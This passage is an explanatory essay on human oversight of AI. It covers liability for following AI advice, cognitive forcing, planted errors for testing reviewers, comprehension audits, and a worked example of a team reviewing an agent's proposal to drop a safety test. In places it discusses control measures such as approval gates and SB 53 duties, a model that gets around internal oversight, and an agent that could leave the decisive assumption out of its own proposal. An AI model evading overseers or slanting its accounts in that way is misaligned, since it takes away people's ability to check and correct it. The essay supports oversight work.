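Holding a person responsible for a decision is fair only if that person could have changed it. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that made the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief called the investigation sloppy and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies, who chose to put such a system into use, more responsible.

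The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a partly automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that doctors could be held legally liable for AI errors in the same way.

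Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that a person can intervene only if she knows when she needs to and has enough control to do it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a signature does not count as oversight if it could not have prevented the harm. If the shortened programme lets a faulty model through, the leader will have signed for it, but management's deadline will have kept her from checking it.

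A person who expects blame may also protect herself by following the AI system's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a doctor who consulted an AI system and then gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of a drug or a much higher one. The patient was always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same choice, so higher ratings meant less risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with data from 2023.

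| The doctor's choice | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Higher dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Higher dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Among doctors who gave the same dose, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose they gave, and by 0.42 points in 2023. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by less, 0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 in 2023. American jurors may therefore be more lenient towards a doctor who gave an unusual treatment if an AI had recommended it.

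German judges rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors. The doctors gave an average rating of 6.03 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose and 5.31 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended the higher dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting its advice were statistically equivalent. The same was true of ratings by the American and German public, so a doctor who gets unusual advice does not clearly gain or lose by rejecting it.

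McLaughlin and Spiess's model assumes that people suffer an extra loss if they depart from advice and turn out to be wrong. These ratings suggest that the assumption is realistic in medicine, at least when the AI recommends standard care. But participants only read a short story, heard no expert witnesses, and gave ratings rather than verdicts.

Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor should consider how likely each choice is to cause harm, because a patient who recovers has no reason to sue. Suppose that every harmed patient sues, and that these patients win 20 percent of lawsuits against doctors who followed the AI and 40 percent against those who did not. A doctor thinks that the AI's choice would cause harm 15 percent of the time and her own 10 percent. Her chance of losing a lawsuit is 3 percent if she follows the AI and 4 percent if she does not, so the worse treatment is legally safer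 for her. If the AI's choice would cause harm 30 percent of the time, following it raises her risk to 6 percent, and she is safer using her own judgement. Liability is therefore most likely to distort a doctor's decision when the two choices carry similar risks of harm.

Pressure to follow AI may grow as its use becomes normal. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports a concern that doctors could face liability for ignoring AI once it is part of the standard of care. The first disputes involving AI may already have begun. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article which said that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

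The same opinion article advises doctors who accept or reject an AI's recommendation to record a reason other than the recommendation itself. This would discourage open deference, and it holds doctors who agree with the AI to the same standard as those who disagree. But the record would not show whether the reason came from the AI. Most analysts in the farm trial repeated their agent's arguments as their own, and their notes would probably have satisfied a court.

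### Approval of AI that improves AI

AI developers face a more specific demand. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several "red lines". One of these rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. The statement has no legal force and does not say what a person must know or do before approving. Bodkin and colleagues interpret it to mean that approval requires comprehension.

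Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) discusses SB 53, California's binding law on frontier AI, in connection with AI systems that modify their own code or training. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's internal oversight. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, so the law can cover unreleased models.

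These duties deal with a model that evades its overseers, but a model can get a proposal approved without evading anyone if its overseer approves everything. If the leader signs the shortened programme without checking it, the agent has not deceived anyone or bypassed a control. The company could describe her sign-off in its published framework without saying how long she had to review the proposal.

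Company law may put some pressure on the people above her. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or who knowingly ignore warnings. Courts have extended a similar duty to senior officers. Stanford Law School argues that these duties could apply to companies that let AI improve itself with little human control, but acknowledges that no court has yet said so. Shareholders would have to show bad faith, not just negligence. Their best evidence would be a record that someone told the directors a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and that the directors went ahead without adequate controls.

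The post, which is guidance rather than law, also recommends isolated test environments, logs that nobody can alter, and a "human approval gate", which stops an AI from taking sensitive actions until a person agrees. In the invented company, a gate would keep the agent from removing the file-access test until the leader approved, but she already expects to approve whatever it proposes. Under the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, she would at least have to explain the proposal before approving it.

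## Procedures that make refusal possible in practice

By the time the leader of the test team has to explain the agent's proposal, she has already read it and has no time left to check it. To make refusal a real option, her company would have to change an earlier step, such as what she writes down before seeing the proposal, or a later one, such as who reviews her decision. Researchers have tested some of these procedures on hundreds of people. Others have only been proposed, and nobody has yet tried the most ambitious one, the comprehension audit.

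### Before the suggestion

People who make their own choice before they see an AI's suggestion have something to compare it with. Choosing first is one form of cognitive forcing, in which a rule or software makes people think before they can go on. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace the method to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a requirement to consider another diagnosis interrupts a hasty judgement.

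*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early experiment on cognitive forcing with AI, which compared three forcing designs with two that only explained the AI's suggestions. The experiment had 199 participants. People relied on wrong suggestions significantly less with the forcing designs, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

The forcing designs also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that people prefer designs that don't make them decide first, trust them more and rate them higher. A team that votes on its own procedure may therefore choose the one that protects it least.

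Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

Researchers who record an answer before consulting an AI system may still change their minds afterwards. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, all 192 participants answered difficult two-option questions and stated how sure they were before consulting a language model. On average, they put the probability that the model's answer was right at about 53 percent before consulting it and 81 percent afterwards. Their own first answers had been right only 55 percent of the time, so they had little reason to stick to them. The study had no group that consulted the model without answering first,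 so it can't show whether answering first helped.

The leader is in a similar position, because she has not read the logs and cannot list the redundant tests from memory. She can still write down what each test is for and what she would need to know before cutting it. For the file-access test, she would need to know whether it ever catches a fault that the permissions test misses. If the agent's answer doesn't include this, she can notice that without knowing more than the agent does.

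When the suggestion concerns an analysis, a researcher can fix her plan in advance, as the experiments with opposing beliefs about immigration suggest she should. She can still change the plan if it turns out to be flawed, though people worry that they will be stuck with it. Recchia and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and methods, then found logical errors in the plan, and some of their statistical models would not run properly. They corrected the errors, listed the changes in an appendix and reported simpler models next to the planned ones. Readers can still tell which results the team predicted and which it noticed later. A researcher who lets an agent propose changes to her plan could keep the same kind of record. The study wasn't designed to test advance plans, though, and it doesn't show that having one makes people refuse more bad suggestions.

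### While people are considering the suggestion

The analysts in the farm trial heard a good case for one method and often none for the other. A researcher can correct this by asking the AI for the best case for each option. Recchia and colleagues tested this by showing half their participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began.

Participants who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. The arguments made people more cautious. Those who read them raised the odds they gave to the model's answer about threefold, compared with about fivefold for the others. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. But the probabilities they stated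 were further from the truth overall. Reading both arguments seems to have made people defer less in general, without clearly helping them tell when they should defer. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models.

The conversations suggest how people manage to reject a wrong answer. Each participant answered four questions, and the model's direct answer to one of them was wrong. Participants still answered correctly in 72 of these 192 cases. In 40 of the 72, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. In 20 others, the model gave the right answer this time. The leader could ask an agent the same thing in several ways within an hour.

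Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts on a task closer to hers, reviewing an AI's plan. Their 214 participants did five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews, and had to judge whether the AI's plan and draft were ready to use. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, some considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

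The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the work more demanding. People who answered them were also more likely to revise their first impression of the plan than people who did neither exercise, though the effect was small. Doing both exercises did not help further and may have done harm. But participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, so asking team members which prompt they like is not a reliable way to choose one. The participants were online workers who spent about an hour on the tasks and had no reason to hurry.

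If the leader asked what the agent's argument assumes, she would quickly find its weak point. The argument assumes that if the file-access test could catch something on its own, it would have done so within fourteen releases. She should write down that assumption herself. In the experiment, an AI model drafted the statements of assumptions and the researchers inspected the plans by hand, but an agent that lists the assumptions behind its own proposal may leave out the one that matters.

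Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking similar questions when the stakes are high, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They did not test these questions. A company could require a written answer before anyone approves. The form should ask for a reason that does not appear in the agent's output, or people may repeat the agent's arguments, as most analysts in the farm trial did.

Which choice requires extra work also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took more effort. Many companies ask for a justification only from people who overrule a system, which gives tired reviewers a reason to approve. The leader's company could instead require paperwork only for dropping a test.

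### After someone has approved it

A second reviewer is most useful if she has not seen the suggestion, so the team has to give her the original question and the data instead of the finished proposal. If the leader asks a colleague whether the file-access test is redundant, the colleague already knows which test is under suspicion. The leader should instead send the list of all twelve tests and ask which ones find faults that no other test finds. This takes longer than getting a signature because the colleague has to repeat some of the work, so it makes sense for a few decisions that are hard to undo.

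Mitchell and colleagues also want a reviewer who gains nothing from an approval, and a second person for consequential actions. They report no trial of either measure, though both seem sensible.

A company can plant mistakes to test whether reviewers notice them. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or retraining. Skitka reported a similar test to NASA, in which 80 students did a simulated flying task and half of them had an automated aid that gave six wrong instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges never were, but on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

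These students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought about 18 percent of its instructions were wrong, three times the true figure, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Asking them whether they distrusted the aid would not have shown how well they checked it. Yet the aid helped, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for those who did not. Planted errors can therefore reveal a weakness in a team even when the AI improves its overall performance.

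Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose a company plants 50 errors in its agents' work, and reviewers find 30 of them along with 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers catch 60 percent of both, so there were about 20 real errors and about eight remain. One reviewer's score is much less precise. If she catches six of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, so the company should pool the results of a whole team.

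A company that tests reviewers with planted errors and counts only the ones they miss may teach them to reject everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act* warns that systematically overcorrecting for automation bias creates a bias against the AI. Ghosh and colleagues checked for this by including two plans without errors and counting how many people rejected them. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before release. Mitchell and colleagues note that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the scores to judge staff. Reviewers would then have a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

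Retrospectives examine real faults that passed review, so no one has to plant any. Chan and colleagues proposed using them to compare quick approvals with careful reading, but Bodkin and colleagues object that the results arrive late and that there is no set threshold at which a company should stop. A retrospective also needs faults to examine, so if the team stops running the file-access test routinely, it should still run the test on a random sample of releases.

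### Over months

These procedures don't help if the reviewers no longer know how to do the work. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do their task without AI, take compulsory breaks and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They also propose that several people share the oversight of long or risky tasks in shifts. Gaube and colleagues agree that companies need to invest deliberately in keeping expertise.

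Both papers make recommendations, but neither reports a trial in which unaided practice kept people better at catching an AI's mistakes. The case for unaided practice rests on indirect evidence, such as the trial with developers learning Trio. Practice does not have to mean giving up AI help for long, since an engineer could work unaided one day in twenty. But the team would have to check that she really did work without AI that day.

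Rotating reviewers too often can weaken a team. When an expert leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the people who extend her work about two months to understand an important system again. If reviewers needed that long after each move, those who moved every three months would still be learning two-thirds of the time. Moving one person at a time would leave someone on the team who knows the system.

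### Making people answer for their checking

A company could also tell people that they will have to account for their decisions. Researchers in the 1990s hoped this would cure automation bias, and Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested it with two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). Bodkin and colleagues cite a related experiment from the same year as evidence that people who feel accountable check more and show less automation bias.

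The result for professional pilots was weaker. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. They did find a difference when they later compared pilots by how accountable they felt, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. If so, making other pilots feel accountable would not necessarily improve their checking. A company also cannot be sure that someone it makes responsible will feel accountable.

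Accountability can also lead people to follow suggestions they should refuse if they expect to be blamed only for wrongly overruling the agent, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The leader's company would do better to ask how she checked the proposal than whether she followed it, and to ask before anyone knows how the release went.

### How a comprehension audit works

Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers who can understand a system, but it doesn't specify how to check that they do. Bodkin and colleagues propose an examination, similar to the oral defence of a thesis, for companies that develop the most advanced AI.

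The auditors examine the people who directed a piece of work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did. The work may be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model, and may consist of hundreds of agent runs. No one has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions.

Ideally the auditors come from outside the company and have access to its code and records. They prepare without telling the contributors, then call a meeting at short notice that might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why people designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on vague replies. They want to know what the contributors understood when they approved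 the work, so contributors have to say if they learned an answer later.

Different matters require different depths of understanding:

- Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, of how the software behaves and of the process they followed, including why they made changes.
- They need to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis of results, and to have considered them properly.
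- They do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does at a deeper level than the field as a whole can.

A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examine. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in a less important part or if someone who knew the answer recently left. It fails if it has even one critical gap.

After a failure, the team must stop developing that piece of work, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, including internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. A department that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. If the meeting does not take place in time, the work stops until it does. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force while it waits. The company may not discipline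 individuals or mark them down for a poor result, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work, so they have to decide how large it should be. Suppose that people do not understand a fraction f of the company's contributions. The probability that one randomly chosen audit finds no failure is 1 − f. If the audits are independent, the probability that n of them all miss the problem is

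(1 − f)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 25 percent, the chance that n independent audits find no failures is 0.75ⁿ. This is just above 1 percent after 16 audits and about 0.75 percent after 17, so 17 audits give at least a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to reach a 99 percent chance. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for several cases.

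| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that audits are independent, so auditors can't use the result of one to predict the next. This assumption fails if they sample from only one part of the company. Suppose one of four equally productive departments understands none of its work and the other three understand all of theirs, so that a quarter of the company's work would fail an audit. If the auditors pick one department at random and do all 17 audits there, they have only a 25 percent chance of finding a failure. If they draw 17 contributions at random from the whole company, the chance returns to about 99 percent, even though all the failures are in one department.

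The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure they come across. If they recognise only half, a failure rate of 25 percent looks like one of 12.5 percent, and they need 35 audits instead of 17.

A small number of random audits can also reveal a serious problem while missing most of the failures. Suppose a company completes 400 contributions in a quarter and would fail on 100 of them. Seventeen random audits would find about four of those failures. That is enough to warn the company, but the other 96 or so would go ahead unless the warning led to a wider search. The leader's decision to drop a test would have about a 4 percent chance of being in the sample. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some cases because they look risky. A sharp fall in review comments, like the one they measured in open-source projects, could be a sign of risk.

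### Objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' work and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the time to set up access and train the auditors. At that rate of about 45 auditor hours per audit, 17 audits a quarter would take about 770 hours, which is small for a large AI company. Ninety would take about 4,100 hours, equivalent to about eight full-time auditors, and few people have the expertise. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the method may be hard to extend beyond the leading companies.

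People might also rehearse their answers. The short notice, unannounced questions and ban on AI-generated answers should make this harder, and auditors can fail a team whose answers sound memorised. Someone who crams the night before will learn more about her work, but too late for that knowledge to have helped her refuse anything when she approved it.

Competitive pressure is a harder problem, because a company behind its rivals has a strong reason to soften the grades or choose lenient auditors, especially because a failure can stop a release. Bodkin and colleagues reply that independent auditors and public reports would help, and that companies also have their own reasons to avoid losing track of their work. They concede that the best protection would be an outside rule that binds all competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit independent evaluators, but neither promise includes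 testing whether staff understand what they approve.

The most important objection for the leader is that a person can understand a suggestion perfectly and still be unable to refuse it. Bodkin and colleagues do not answer this directly, and one of their own invented examples illustrates it. A team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure, and the auditors pass the team because its members understand the system, including the part they put off. The leader can also explain what nobody has checked, so she would probably pass too.

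They could only reply that they never promised more. They describe comprehension as a precondition of responsible oversight and say that audits do not make automated research safe. Auditors would record errors of scientific judgement as recommendations, without failing anyone for them. This is consistent, but it leaves half of the problem to other procedures, because an audit tests whether people can recognise a need to intervene, not whether they have the control to do it. Auditors could cover some of this by asking what would have led the team to reject the suggestion and whether the team had time to find out.

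No company has piloted the audits, and a pilot may be hard to interpret, because finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood everything or that the questions were too easy. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and would settle for measuring cost, feasibility and whether two auditors give the same grades. A pilot could also include a few meetings in which people present work they had no part in. If the auditors passed them too, the audit would not be measuring understanding.

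### What the test team would do differently

The team cannot use every procedure in one week and doesn't need to. On Monday, before opening the agent's answer, the leader and two engineers each write down what the twelve tests are for and which they would cut. They agree to keep every test unless someone has a reason to drop it that did not come from the agent. Their software could hide the answer until they have finished, which would be a small case of algorithmic resignation. The leader also tells management that the programme will take nine days unless the team finds a cut it can justify. Then, if she keeps the file-access test on Friday, she will be doing what she said she would do and won't have to defend a hunch.

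On Tuesday they read the proposal and ask the agent for the best case for keeping the test. Then they write down what the original argument assumes and check whether fourteen releases are enough to support it. Suppose one release in twenty has a fault that only the file-access test can catch. The chance that fourteen releases in a row have no such fault is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent. If one release in ten had such a fault, the chance would still be 23 percent. The pattern in the logs is real, but the team would quite often see it even if the test were necessary. This calculation takes a few minutes, and no one has to read the logs to do it.

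On Wednesday the leader sends the list of tests to the engineer who designed the file-access test. The engineer has not seen the proposal and gains nothing from an earlier release. She may well remember the old prototype when asked which tests find faults that all the others miss.

On Friday the team still doesn't know whether the agent is right, so it keeps the longer test for this release. The following week, two engineers spend three days planting 20 different file-access faults in a small model. If the permissions test misses even a few, the team can reject the agent's advice. If it catches all 20, the team has its own evidence for following the advice, although the permissions test could plausibly still miss up to about 14 percent of such faults. The team might then run the longer test on only one in four releases, chosen at random. This would save an average of two and a quarter days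 per release, instead of the three saved by dropping the test entirely, and would give the team a chance to find out if it was wrong to rely on the permissions test.

Management may order a six-day programme anyway, without waiting. The leader can't prevent that, but she can decline to certify that her team has checked the cut, and she can tell the release committee in writing that nobody knows whether the two tests catch the same faults.
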